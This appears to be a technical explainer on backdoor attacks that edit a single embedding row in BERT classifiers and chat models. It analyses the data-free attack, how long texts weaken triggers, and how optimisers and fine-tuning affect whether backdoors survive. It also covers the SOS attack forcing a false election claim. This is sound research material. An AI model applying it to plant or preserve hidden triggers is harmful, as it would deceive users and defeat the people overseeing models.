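This comparison slightly favors embedding poisoning, because Yang and colleagues' baseline trains on labelled examples with no penalty for drift on clean text. The general objective includes such a penalty, and computing it requires only the original model's outputs, which an attacker can get for Wikipedia passages as easily as for reviews. Retraining with this penalty might have done less damage, though it could not have matched embedding poisoning's exact guarantee.

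When the attacker had reviews, both methods usually reached a success rate near 100%, and full retraining lowered accuracy by between about half a point and five points. The learned row did clearly worse in only two cases. In both, the attacker had only the short texts of SST-2, while the victim classified much longer reviews.

The methods differ even more on sentence-pair tasks. In QQP, a dataset of question pairs from Quora, the model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In QNLI, it has to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The learned row reached a 100% attack success rate on both tasks, whether it was trained on data from the same task, the other task or general text. Retraining all the weights on data from the other task also gave a 100% success rate, but clean accuracy fell to 48.22% on QNLI and 26.97% on QQP. Yang and colleagues attribute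 this drop to the different relations between sentences in the two datasets. Retraining on one dataset teaches the model the wrong relation for the other, which can't happen when the rest of the model is frozen.

They also planted five backdoors at once in a model trained on SST-5, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with five labels instead of two. They gave each label its own trigger and learned a separate embedding row for each trigger. All five reached attack success rates of nearly 100%. Clean accuracy stayed at 54.59%, the same as for the unaltered model, whereas full retraining lowered it to 53.57% with task data and 51.45% without. The locality proof explains why adding triggers is easy. When a text contains only one of the five triggers, the model doesn't use the other four rows, so the attacker can learn each row independently.

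### The data-free theorem

Yang and colleagues justify the use of Wikipedia text with what they call the Data-Free Attacking Theorem. Let S be the set of all finite sequences of words from the vocabulary, sensible or not, and let D be the victim's dataset. Every text in D is a sequence of words, so D is a subset of S. The theorem is then:

if g(x ⊕ t) = y for all x in S, then g(z ⊕ t) = y for all z in D.

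This is true, but the proof uses only the fact that what holds for a whole set holds for each part of it, and nothing specific to transformers, embeddings or backdoors. The hard part is establishing the premise, which covers every possible text. There are about 7 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of just ten BERT tokens, so nobody can check it by trying them all.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that S is too large to sample sufficiently, so they learn the row on a sample from S′, a much smaller set of sentences from a general corpus. The theorem doesn't apply to S′, because film reviews are not Wikipedia passages and so D is not a subset of S′. Success on one therefore doesn't logically imply success on the other. The attack relies instead on generalisation, meaning that what works on a sample also works on similar cases, and whether that happens here is an empirical question.

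The premise is false for at least one of the paper's own models. The data-free row for IMDb had an attack success rate of 98.61%, so 1.39% of negative reviews kept their label, or roughly 170 of the 12,500 in the test set. Each of those reviews is in S and is therefore a counterexample. Weakening the premise to say that the trigger works on nearly all texts would not make the argument valid. Almost every sequence in S is gibberish, and the reviews that a user cares about are a tiny fraction of S, so a property can hold for nearly all of S and fail for all of D.

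*RAP* provides better evidence for broad generalisation. It learned a row for "cf" on Amazon reviews, then tested it on three kinds of text. The success rate was 99.99% on both Amazon reviews and WikiText, and 99.98% on texts made of random words. A classifier with all its weights retrained did almost as well, falling from 99.99% on reviews to 99.56% on random words. So the learned vector's effect does not seem to depend on the surrounding text being a review, or even being English. The data-free attack goes in the other direction, learning the row on general text and applying it to the task, but these results and the high success rates in the table together make a good empirical case for broad generalisation. The tests on WikiText and random words used only 200-word texts.

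The experiment with five triggers contradicts the premise in a different way. Suppose "mn" should produce label 1 and "cf" label 2. A text with both triggers can be made by inserting either one into a text that already contains the other, so the premise requires it to receive both labels. The classifier gives only one label, so the premise can be true for at most one of the two triggers. This matters little to an attacker, who will avoid using two triggers at once, but no model with triggers for different labels can satisfy the theorem's condition for all of them.

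### Why long texts are harder

The learned row had its lowest success rate, 73.11%, on Amazon reviews when the attacker's data was SST-2. The rate was 99.94% when the attacker used 300-word Wikipedia passages instead. SST-2's training texts average ten words, while Amazon reviews average about 78. Wikipedia articles have little to do with shopping, so the short SST-2 texts must have had some disadvantage that outweighed their more relevant content.

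Yang and colleagues tested this by learning rows from general text cut to different lengths, from 5 to 300 words. Against SST-2, even five-word passages were enough. Against IMDb and Amazon, passages under 50 words gave poor results, while those over 200 words had success rates above 90%. They conclude that the attacker's texts should be at least as long as the victim's.

The following toy example uses invented numbers and does not describe BERT, but it shows why length matters. Suppose a classifier scores each word, averages the scores (mean pooling) and labels the review positive if the average is above zero. If the ordinary words in a negative review average −0.5, ten of them total −5, so a single trigger must score more than 5 to change the label. In a review of 230 words, about the length of an IMDb review, they total −115, so the trigger must score more than 115. A trigger trained to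 score 6 would change the label of every such review with ten ordinary words, but of none with twelve or more.

Attention changes the calculation because the words no longer count equally. Suppose each of n ordinary words has an attention score of 0 and the trigger has a score of c. After the softmax, the trigger's weight is

α = eᶜ / (eᶜ + n)

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, derive the same formula, except that their n includes the favoured position, for a small transformer that has to focus on the first symbol of a string. Let v be the trigger's contribution. The label changes if αv − 0.5(1 − α) is above zero, which works out as

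v > 0.5 n / eᶜ

With c = 0, this is the mean-pooling rule. Each extra unit of attention score divides the required contribution by about 2.7.

| Trigger's score advantage, c | Weight among 10 words | Weight among 230 words | Needed against 10 words | Needed against 230 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean pooling) | 0.09 | 0.004 | 5 | 115 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.93 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

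With an advantage of 8, the trigger takes almost all the attention in a short text and 93% of it in a long one. The embedding row can produce this advantage because the model computes the trigger's keys from it, and the search can turn the row towards the direction that the frozen attention parameters weight most heavily.

The row for c = 3 suggests why short training texts produce a weak trigger. A trigger with an advantage of 3 and a contribution of 1 changes the label in a ten-word text, where it needs only 0.25, but fails in a 230-word text, where it needs 5.7. An attacker who trains only on ten-word texts never sees this failure. Once the probability of the target label is close to one on those texts, the loss is close to zero, and so is the gradient that would have raised the advantage to 8. Training on long texts keeps the loss high until the trigger is strong enough to change their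 labels, and a trigger that strong also works on short texts.

Chiang and Cholak observed much the same effect in a harmless setting. They trained transformers to decide whether a string of zeros and ones begins with a one, and found that the models could generalise poorly from shorter to longer strings. To address this, they multiplied the attention scores by log n, a factor that BERT's attention doesn't have. This turns eᶜ into nᶜ, so the favoured position's exponential grows with the number of competing positions.

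The number of triggers matters as well as their strength. Kurita and colleagues used about one trigger for every eleven words, so longer texts got more triggers. Under mean pooling, with ordinary words again at −0.5, each trigger would then need to contribute about 5.5 whatever the length of the text.

Length does not explain all of the variation. With SST-2 as the attacker's data, the success rate was 95.86% on IMDb and only 73.11% on the much shorter Amazon reviews. IMDb reviews received more triggers, but at one per hundred words they were no denser than in a typical Amazon review. Subject matter may account for part of the gap, since SST-2 and IMDb both contain film reviews while Amazon's cover many products. The classifiers for IMDb and Amazon were also trained separately, and the Amazon classifier was more accurate, so its negative predictions may have been harder to change. The experiment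 with general text of different lengths is cleaner evidence for the effect of length because the source of the text stayed the same.

The toy formula also implies that any fixed trigger fails in a long enough text. With c = 8 and v = 1, this happens at about 6,000 words. Hahn proved a general result of this kind in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). Replacing one input symbol changes the final activation of a transformer with softmax attention by at most a constant divided by the input length n. The main step of the proof bounds the weight attention can give to one position. If attention scores lie between −A and A, no weight can exceed e²ᴬ/(n − 1), and a fixed number of layers can multiply this only by a constant.

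As a negative review containing the trigger gets longer, the model's output converges with its output for the same review with a neutral word in the trigger's place. If the model remains confident that the neutral version is negative, the trigger must fail once the review is long enough. This is another reason to doubt the data-free theorem's premise, which covers texts of every length.

The result matters little in practice for real classifiers. The constant grows exponentially with the attention scores, as in the toy example, and Hahn notes that a transformer may perform well on inputs of any limited length. Chiang and Cholak also show that layer normalisation, the rescaling step after each part of a BERT layer, can break the proof's smoothness assumption because it can magnify a tiny difference to a standard size. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, and software usually cuts off longer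 texts, so if a trigger fails in a very long document, the more likely cause is that it was in the part that was cut off.

### When an edit reaches other inputs

The locality proof covers only inputs that do not contain the trigger token. The model's output can still change on a clean text that happens to contain it, and some of the test sets include such texts. In the results above, clean accuracy fell from 93.58% to 93.57% on IMDb, from 97.03% to 97.00% on Amazon, and from 91.41% to 91.38% on QQP. Yang and colleagues reasonably call the drop negligible, but they also argue that the penalty for drift is always zero, which can't be quite right for these datasets.

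By the bound on accuracy, a fall of 0.03 points on Amazon's 400,000 test reviews means that at least 120 reviews contain the trigger. The same reasoning gives about twelve question pairs on QQP and two or three reviews on IMDb. Accuracy on each dataset was also the same whichever texts the attacker used to learn the row, as we would expect if the same few test texts contained the trigger and received the target label each time. The triggers can appear in ordinary text. "Cf" is an abbreviation for "compare", and the version of BERT in these experiments converts text to lower case, so "MB" for megabytes in a review of a memory card becomes "mb".

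If an attacker edits the rows of common words, a large share of inputs will contain an edited token. Their outputs are no longer guaranteed to stay the same, and only training can keep them close to normal. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, edited the rows of sets of ordinary words, in one case "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". They wanted the backdoor to respond only when all three were present, so their training data had to include correctly labelled texts with only some of the words. On IMDb, clean accuracy was 93.49%, against 93.46% for the unaltered model. When they inserted sentences containing only part of the trigger set into negative reviews, the edited model classified 8.35% as positive. An unaltered classifier mislabelled about 5% to 7% in similar tests. The edited model therefore behaves almost normally on ordinary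 reviews, but this result was measured and could differ on other data, whereas an input with no edited tokens is certain to produce the same output as before. Editing more rows also exposes more inputs to changes. EmbedX, for example, is an attack that aligns the embeddings of real tokens with one learned vector, according to Das and colleagues.

A trigger token can occur in a text without appearing as a separate word, because it may be a piece of a longer word. The same study of stealthiness reports that in a toxicity detection case, some offensive words contain pieces identical to the trigger tokens. Searching the text for "cf" or "mb" as a separate word will miss these cases, so the share q in the bound on accuracy must be computed from the tokenised texts. Searching for the same letters anywhere in a word can produce false matches, because BERT's vocabulary has separate entries for a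 piece at the start of a word and for the same letters later in a word. Each entry has its own row, so editing one does not change the other.

Weight tying breaks the proof at a different point, because the lookup is no longer the only use of the row. In a text generator with tied weights, the score of token j is the dot product h · E[j], where h is the model's final vector. Suppose the trigger does not occur in the input. The proof still shows that h is unchanged, and so are the scores of all other tokens. But the trigger's own score changes by

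Δ = h · (w* − w₀)

where w₀ is the original row. This happens on every input. If p_t is the trigger's original probability as the next token and p_j that of another token, the softmax gives the new probabilities

p′_t = p_t e^Δ / (1 + p_t(e^Δ − 1))

p′_j = p_j / (1 + p_t(e^Δ − 1))

The probabilities of all other tokens shrink by the same factor, so their ratios to one another stay the same. For a rare trigger, the effect can be tiny. If p_t is one in a million and Δ is 5, the trigger's probability rises to about 148 in a million, and every other token loses about 0.015% of its probability. But the exponential grows quickly, and with Δ = 14 the model would produce the trigger as its next token about 55% of the time.

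If an attacker trains the row only for its effect as an input, they have no control over Δ, which depends on h and so varies from text to text. The objective therefore needs a penalty for drift on clean inputs, which it did not need for classifiers. The edit also destroys the original row's information about when to predict the token. Lopardo and colleagues found that in the tied version of OLMo-1B, the length of a row rises with the token's frequency until the token has occurred about 10,000 times, so a rare token tends to have a short row. Rescaling the learned row to the original row's length, as Yang and colleagues do, limits the shift in the token's score.

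With tied weights, a clean prompt can cause the model to generate the trigger. The token then becomes part of the input at the next step and can activate the backdoor even though no user typed it.

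## Why the edit survives further training, and when it does not

Fine-tuning a downloaded classifier changes millions of weights but usually leaves a rare trigger's embedding row almost as the attacker set it. Whether the backdoor also survives depends on the victim's training settings and on what happens to the layers that process that row.

### The gradient of an embedding row

The vector that enters the first layer at position i is hᵢ = E[xᵢ] + pᵢ + sᵢ, as before. The row E[t] is part of this sum only where xᵢ = t. A small change in the row shifts hᵢ by the same amount at each of those positions and has no effect at any other. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L for the row is therefore

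∇L with respect to E[t] = Σ ∂L/∂hᵢ, summed over all positions i where xᵢ = t

In "a bad film with a bad ending", the gradient for the "bad" row is the sum of the gradients from the second and sixth words. If the fine-tuning data never contain t, the sum for t's row has no terms, so its gradient is exactly zero in every batch. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* derives the same rule for a recurrent network that reads one word at a time. At each step, only the current word's input row changes, so training updates the rows of rare words only a few times.

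Kurita and colleagues expected a rare trigger's gradient to be "close to zero", which holds on average but not on the few texts that contain the trigger. A backdoored model labels a negative review containing the trigger as positive with near certainty. Cross-entropy is large for confident mistakes, so one such review in the training data can produce a large gradient that works against the backdoor.

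### When a row with zero gradient still moves

Plain gradient descent doesn't change a weight whose gradient is zero. Most people who fine-tune transformers use more elaborate optimisers, and some of these move a weight even when its gradient is zero. The calculations below are derived from the optimisers' published update rules, not measured on a backdoored model.

Adam, the optimiser in both Kurita and colleagues' and Yang and colleagues' main experiments, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of g². Call them m and u. With the default settings in PyTorch's *Adam*, the documentation of a widely used software library, the updates are

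m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

u ← 0.999 u + 0.001 g²

weight ← weight − η m / (√u + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is 10⁻⁸. (Adam also corrects m and u for having started at zero, which matters mostly early in training.) If the token never occurs, m and u stay at zero, and so does the step.

If the token occurs once, however, its row keeps moving in later batches, because m, Adam's running average of the gradient, takes time to fade. Late in a long run, the first step is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times the learning rate. Each later step is about a tenth smaller than the one before, and all the steps add up to about 32 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, an entry of 0.05 in the row would move by about 0.0006, or 1.3%. Nine tenths of this movement happens in batches that don't contain the token. PyTorch's *SparseAdam* updates only the entries with non-zero gradients, whereas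 ordinary Adam updates all of them.

The size of the gradient cancels out of this calculation because it appears in both m and √u. A review that strongly contradicts the backdoor therefore moves the row no further than one that mildly contradicts it, as long as both gradients are well above ε. This limits the damage to the backdoor from a few accidental appearances of the trigger.

Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero to discourage overfitting, affects rows whose tokens never appear. In AdamW, a version of Adam, the pull is separate from the gradient. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, each step first subtracts the learning rate times the decay coefficient times the weight. With ρ for the coefficient, an unused row after T steps is

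w_T = (1 − ηρ)ᵀ w₀

Three passes through SST-2 in batches of 32 take about 6,314 steps. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the default coefficient of 0.01, weight decay shrinks the trigger's embedding row by about 0.13% without changing its direction. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero, as in Kurita and colleagues' experiments, the row shrinks by about half as much. At the constant rate, halving the row's length would take about 3.5 million steps, or 550 such runs.

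An older form of weight decay, the L2 penalty, has a very different effect inside Adam. Here the optimiser adds ρw to the gradient before it computes the two averages. For an unused row, ρw is the whole gradient, so m is about ρw and √u is about ρ|w|. The coefficient cancels, and each entry moves towards zero by nearly the full learning rate at every step:

step ≈ η ρw / (ρ|w|) = ±η

At this pace, an entry of 0.05 would reach zero in 2,500 steps. The pace slows as the entry shrinks, because u still reflects earlier, larger gradients, but the entry gets close to zero within the 6,314 steps. Under AdamW, the same entry would end at 0.0499. An L2 penalty inside Adam could therefore erase a trigger's row even if no one suspected a backdoor. It would also erase the rows of all other tokens missing from the training data, so the model would lose much of its information about rare words. PyTorch's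 Adam sets the penalty's coefficient to zero by default, so this happens only if the user turns the penalty on.

### Tied and frozen embedding matrices

In a text generator with tied weights, the trigger's row also serves as an output vector, and every prediction produces a gradient for it. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* gives this gradient for token k as

p_k h if k is not the correct next token, and (p_k − 1) h if it is

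where p_k is the probability the model gives to token k and h is its final vector. Each row of a tied matrix therefore changes at every step, whether or not its token occurs.

With plain gradient descent, the effect on a rare trigger is negligible. If the trigger's predicted probability p_k is one in a million, each step moves its row by a millionth of the learning rate times the hidden state h. But Adam rescales small gradients, so the factor of one in a million largely cancels, provided the gradient stays well above Adam's ε. An entry of h that keeps the same sign from batch to batch could then move the corresponding entry of the row by nearly the full learning rate at each step. If the sign varies, many of the steps cancel. These updates make the token less likely as an output but aren't directly connected to what it does as an input, so they could weaken the backdoor or leave it intact.

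Measurements from pretraining fit the idea that training changes rows more through their output role than through their input role. Lopardo and colleagues tracked the untied input and output matrices of OLMo-1B from the start of training. After 20,000 steps, the input matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with its initial values, compared with 0.56 for the output matrix.

A BERT classifier does not produce these output-side gradients because it no longer scores vocabulary tokens. But some users continue training BERT to fill in masked words in their own documents before adding a classifier. During that stage, BERT again uses the tied table to score tokens, so output-side gradients reach the trigger's row.

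Users can also freeze the embedding matrix. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, a common way to adapt large models with less compute, usually does this because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that add a correction to some of the layers. According to PyTorch's documentation, its optimisers skip weights that have no gradient but still take a step when the gradient is zero. Weight decay therefore shrinks an unused row in a trainable matrix but not in a frozen one. If the matrix is frozen, the edited row stays exactly as the attacker set it, even if the trigger appears in the training data.

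### An unchanged row can lose its effect

A row's survival doesn't guarantee the backdoor's survival, because the output also depends on how the later layers process the row. Let M be the target label's score minus the other label's score on a triggered text, so the backdoor works when M is above zero. Write w for the trigger's row and φ for all the other weights. For small changes, fine-tuning alters M by about

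∇M(w) · Δw + ∇M(φ) · Δφ

where the two gradients are with respect to w and φ. If the row doesn't move, the first term is zero. The second term usually isn't, because the victim's training changes φ. Clean data give the optimiser no reason to keep M positive, and also no direct reason to reduce it.

How much change the backdoor can survive therefore depends on how strong it was at the start. If the altered model gives the target label a probability of 99.9%, M is about 6.9, and fine-tuning has to lower the score difference by that amount to change the label. In the toy attention model from the previous section, a trigger with a contribution of 1 and an attention advantage of 8 changed the label of a 230-word review. If training lowered the advantage to 3, the trigger would need a contribution of 5.7, so it would fail even if its embedding row stayed the same.

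Li and colleagues write that earlier attacks faded because fine-tuning changes the model's "inner connections", which can erase the backdoor even though the triggers are rare enough that fine-tuning may leave them unchanged.

### Which layers fine-tuning changes

An edited embedding row would be fairly safe if fine-tuning mostly changed the layers furthest from it, and several studies of BERT suggest that it does. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) compared attention patterns before and after fine-tuning and found the largest changes in the last two layers on every task except QQP. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) also found that fine-tuning mainly affects the top layers, though the extent varies by task. Training BERT to parse sentences changed most of the model, while training it to answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another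 caused much shallower changes. Even the upper layers keep much of their original behaviour. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports correlations above 0.5 between the upper layers' representations before and after fine-tuning.

Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning has a weaker effect on sentences unlike those in the training data. A review with "cf" in the middle is unusual in this way, so fine-tuning might have less effect on it than on ordinary reviews. The researchers did not test backdoors, so this is only a possible explanation for why the edit survives.

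These studies measure attention patterns and representations, not weights. A layer's output depends on every weight below it, so small changes throughout the network can add up to a large difference at the top. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes only the top layers' weights, but their evidence also comes from outputs. They planted a backdoor in every layer, fine-tuned the model, and attached the classifier to each layer in turn. The backdoor still worked in the lower layers and had weakened in the top few, but this doesn't show how far each layer's weights moved.

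*LayerNorm* (2024) compared the weights directly. For each component of BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, it computed

D = (1/n) Σ |weight after − weight before|

over the component's n weights. On most of the tasks, the largest change was in the layer normalisation at the output of a layer. The parameters of this step act on all positions alike, so a change learned from clean reviews also alters how the network treats the trigger. The same goes for the matrices that compute the attention values. *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning affected them heavily.

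The evidence on depth thus favors an attacker who edits an embedding row, because the first layers to process that row seem to change least in what they compute. It doesn't guarantee that the edit survives, since the same information must also pass through the layers that change most.

### One altered row after clean fine-tuning

To test whether embedding poisoning survives in practice, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned altered models on clean SST-2 or IMDb data for up to three passes and kept the version with the best accuracy on clean validation data. The table gives the attack success rate after this training, then clean accuracy, both in per cent. RIPPLES is Kurita and colleagues' full attack.

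| Victim's data (attacker's data) | Unaltered model | All weights retrained | RIPPLES | One row learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (same) | 7.24 / 92.66 | 100 / 92.43 | 100 / 92.54 | 100 / 92.43 |
| SST-2 (IMDb) | 7.24 / 92.66 | 94.16 / 92.66 | 99.53 / 92.20 | 100 / 93.23 |
| IMDb (same) | 8.65 / 93.40 | 98.59 / 93.77 | 98.11 / 88.69 | 98.84 / 93.47 |
| IMDb (SST-2) | 8.65 / 93.40 | 34.60 / 93.78 | 98.21 / 88.59 | 98.33 / 93.70 |

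The single-row edit kept a success rate of at least 98.33% in all four cases. When the attacker used SST-2 and the victim fine-tuned on IMDb, the success rate of the backdoor in the fully retrained model fell to 34.60%. The RIPPLES backdoor also survived in that case, but it lowered clean accuracy on IMDb by nearly five points, which a careful user might notice.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the fully retrained model failed because SST-2 texts are much shorter than IMDb reviews. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because in their experiments without further fine-tuning, full retraining on SST-2 text gave a 98.59% success rate on IMDb reviews. The victim's model had learned IMDb before the attack in those experiments, rather than after it, but short texts evidently did not prevent the backdoor from working on long reviews. Training on IMDb after the attack probably overwrote much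 of what the other weights had contributed to the backdoor.

This training may have changed the learned row. The small drop in clean accuracy in the previous section suggests that some IMDb test reviews contain the trigger, and the training reviews probably include a few as well. By the estimate for Adam above, nine isolated appearances at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would change an entry of 0.05 by at most about 11%. Any change that did occur was not enough to disable the backdoor.

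These results cover an easy transfer, from one set of film reviews to another. The edited row might have little effect if the victim fine-tuned the model to detect spam, just as RIPPLES triggers transferred poorly from film reviews to abusive tweets. The learning rates were probably low too. Yang and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁵ for their clean SST-2 classifier and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for IMDb, and they report no test of the edited row at higher rates.

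### The victim's training settings

Kurita and colleagues tested the full RIPPLES attack on SST-2 with full data knowledge, varying the victim's settings one at a time. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the plain method that multiplies each batch's gradient by the learning rate.

| Victim's fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 32 | 100 | 92.3 |
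| Weight decay of 10⁻⁵ added | 100 | 91.3 |
| SGD instead of Adam | 100 | 91.4 |
| Batches of 8 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 65.0 | 90.1 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 8 | 63.1 | 90.7 |

The higher learning rate accounts for almost all of the drop in the attack's success. Reducing the batch size to 8 quadruples the number of steps to about 25,000, but on its own it lowered the attack's success by only 0.3 points. Making each step 2.5 times as large, without adding steps, lowered it by 35 points. The backdoor seems to withstand many small steps better than fewer large ones, which fits the expectation that RIPPLe's penalty helps least against large steps.

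A change in the trigger's row probably didn't cause the drop. If SST-2 doesn't contain the trigger, the row's gradient is zero at any learning rate, and weight decay would shrink the row by a fraction of a per cent at most. Changes to the other weights, which RIPPLES also trains, are a more likely cause. If so, more than a third of the triggered reviews went back to their correct label even though the attacker's vector was still in place.

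The weight decay and SGD results are weaker evidence that the edit survives training than they seem. Kurita and colleagues describe the optimiser only as Adam, so it is unclear how they applied weight decay. With decoupled decay, as in AdamW, a coefficient of 10⁻⁵ would shrink an unused row by about one part in a million, too little to disable any attack. With an L2 penalty inside Adam, the same coefficient would pull the row strongly towards zero, and a 100% success rate would be remarkable. They also give no separate learning rate for SGD, which at 2 × 10⁻⁵ would move most weights much less than Adam does. The good accuracy on clean inputs doesn't show that the victim's training changed the model much, because the attacker had already trained it on SST-2.

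A mismatch between the attacker's and the victim's learning rates could also have caused the drop. Kurita and colleagues checked this by using 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the attack as well. Against a victim with the same rate and batches of 8, the success rate was 60.2%, slightly below the 63.1% for the original attack. They suggest that a victim could defend against the attack by using a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down. This would reduce accuracy somewhat, and it would not work equally well on all tasks. On the offensive tweets of OffensEval, with the same settings, RIPPLES had a success rate of 100% with full data knowledge, 91.3% when the attacker had other tweets and 81.7% when the attacker had Jigsaw comments.

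Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with batches of 32. On SST-2, plain poisoning and RIPPLe without surgery both worked at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but their success rates fell below 50% by 7 × 10⁻⁵. The paper gives the normal range for BERT as 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, so an ordinary choice of learning rate by the victim can make a large difference. At 10⁻⁴, plain poisoning had a success rate of 12.0%, close to the clean model's 8.9%, while their own attack, which plants the backdoor in every layer, kept 56.5%. An embedding edit might have the same advantage in the lower layers, but Li and colleagues did not test an edit to a single row of the embedding matrix.

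### Several rounds of fine-tuning

Users often fine-tune a model more than once. Cui and colleagues tested this on small text generators with a backdoor that made them answer triggered SST-2 prompts with a fixed refusal. They fine-tuned the altered models on clean SST-2 data, then on grade-school mathematics and Python programming, mixing in some SST-2 examples so the models would not forget sentiment classification. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, at the start and after each round.

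| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain poisoning | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| Trigger chosen for initial success | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| Direct edit of MLP weights (BadEdit) | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| Trigger chosen for persistence | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

A backdoor's initial success rate was a poor predictor of whether it would survive further training. On the Qwen model, two backdoors started at 100%, but after the first round one had fallen to 4% while the other remained at 100%. BadEdit worked only about half the time at first, but its success rate barely fell. All the figures are whole percentages, which suggests about a hundred test prompts per result, so changes of a few points mean little.

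The backdoor's survival also depended on whether the model retained the original task. When Cui and colleagues left the SST-2 examples out of the second round, the most persistent backdoor fell to 67% on the Qwen model, and accuracy on clean SST-2 prompts was only 81%. With the examples included, the figures were 100% and 88%. Freezing part of the model instead kept the backdoor at 100% and clean accuracy at 95%, but the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, against about 46% with either of the other methods. Measures that protect a skill can therefore also protect a backdoor attached to it, so clean fine-tuning is an unreliable defence.

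None of these attacks changes only an embedding row, and the triggers were ten tokens long for the Qwen model and fifteen for the Llama model, so the results can't show how well a single altered row would survive several rounds of training. The gradient rule extends to any number of rounds if the model's weights are untied and the token never appears. But the token could appear in any new dataset, and a string that is rare in film reviews may be common elsewhere. For example, "cf", "bb" and "mb" are plausible variable names in Python programs.

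## From classifiers to text generation: what one input vector can control

The one-row edits described so far only had to push a classifier towards one of a few labels. A model that writes text makes a new choice at every token, so a backdoor that forces a whole sentence has to win many choices in a row. Write y₁, …, yₘ for the tokens of the target sentence and w for the trigger's row. The probability that the model writes the sentence is

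p_w(y₁ | x ⊕ t) × p_w(y₂ | x ⊕ t, y₁) × … × p_w(yₘ | x ⊕ t, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

To produce a specific 20-token sentence 99% of the time, the model needs a probability of about 99.95% for each token. Later tokens are usually easier, because the model can often predict the rest of a sentence from the first half alone. The edited row may therefore have most of its effect on the early tokens.

Much of the early research avoided this problem. *MEGen* (2025), which plants backdoors in text generators by editing their weights, notes that traditional methods were mostly limited to yes-or-no tasks.

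Experiments on classifiers also can't show whether a new row selects a behaviour or adds one, because a classifier can already give every label an attacker might want. A text generator may already be able to answer in one sentence, so the row would only have to select that ability. But if the attacker wants the model to translate into a language absent from its training data, the row would have to add the ability to do so.

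### One learned row in a chat model

In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) extended the one-row edit to four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral and two sizes of Vicuna. They again froze the model except for one row, which they trained using the negative logarithm of the product above as the loss.

Their first goal was to make the model write a fixed sentence whatever the user asked, such as the false claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a target text on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three sentences, two sets of questions and four models, the scores ranged from 0.961 to 1.000. On 1,000 test instructions, the smaller Vicuna wrote the exact sentence 999 times.

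The second goal was harder because the output had to depend on the question as well as the trigger. The model had to answer normally, but in the style of a pirate. Another language model rated the style of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating of 7 or more as a success. Between 84% and 99% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the questions. The ratings measured only style, not whether the answers stayed correct.

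All the edited models kept their scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, as the locality proof predicts for text without the trigger.

With one training example, the smaller Vicuna still answered like a pirate 91 times out of 100. One example can't teach a model how pirates talk, so the vector must have selected a style the model had already learned. Producing the fixed sentences required little more than that, because a chat model can already repeat almost any sentence on request.

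The pirate style also transferred less well than the fixed sentences. When Yang, Backes and colleagues learned a vector on one set of questions and tested it on the other, the fixed-sentence scores stayed at 0.994 or above. The pirate success rate fell to 92 out of 100 in one direction and 79 in the other, compared with 97 and 98 for vectors learned on the matching questions. This kind of generalisation, which the data-free attack on classifiers relied on, seems less dependable when the output has to vary with the input.

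### How much text one vector can hold

A fixed sentence uses only a small part of what an input vector can carry. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, looked for the limit. They froze the language model, placed one vector in front of a text, and adjusted the vector until the model predicted the text's tokens correctly. They trained a separate vector for each text. The table gives the lengths, in tokens, of the longest passages the models could reproduce from one vector.

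| Model | Text from books | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

Fan fiction published after the models' release gave almost the same limits as the books, so the models weren't simply recalling passages from their training data. Model size alone doesn't determine the limit, since Pythia-2.8B's limit was only 128 tokens, a quarter of that of the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

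There is also a theoretical upper bound. If a vector has d numbers of b bits each and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, the vector can specify at most

L ≤ d × b / log₂|V|

arbitrary tokens. Llama-3.2-1B has vectors of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, they hold 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens from its vocabulary of 128,256. Choosing between two labels takes one bit.

The vector only has to supply the information that the model can't predict. Kuratov and colleagues measured this information by how many bits the vector reduced the text's cross-entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction averaged about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. The vector carries roughly the same amount of information in both cases, but the model can reproduce more of a book because the book's tokens are more predictable.

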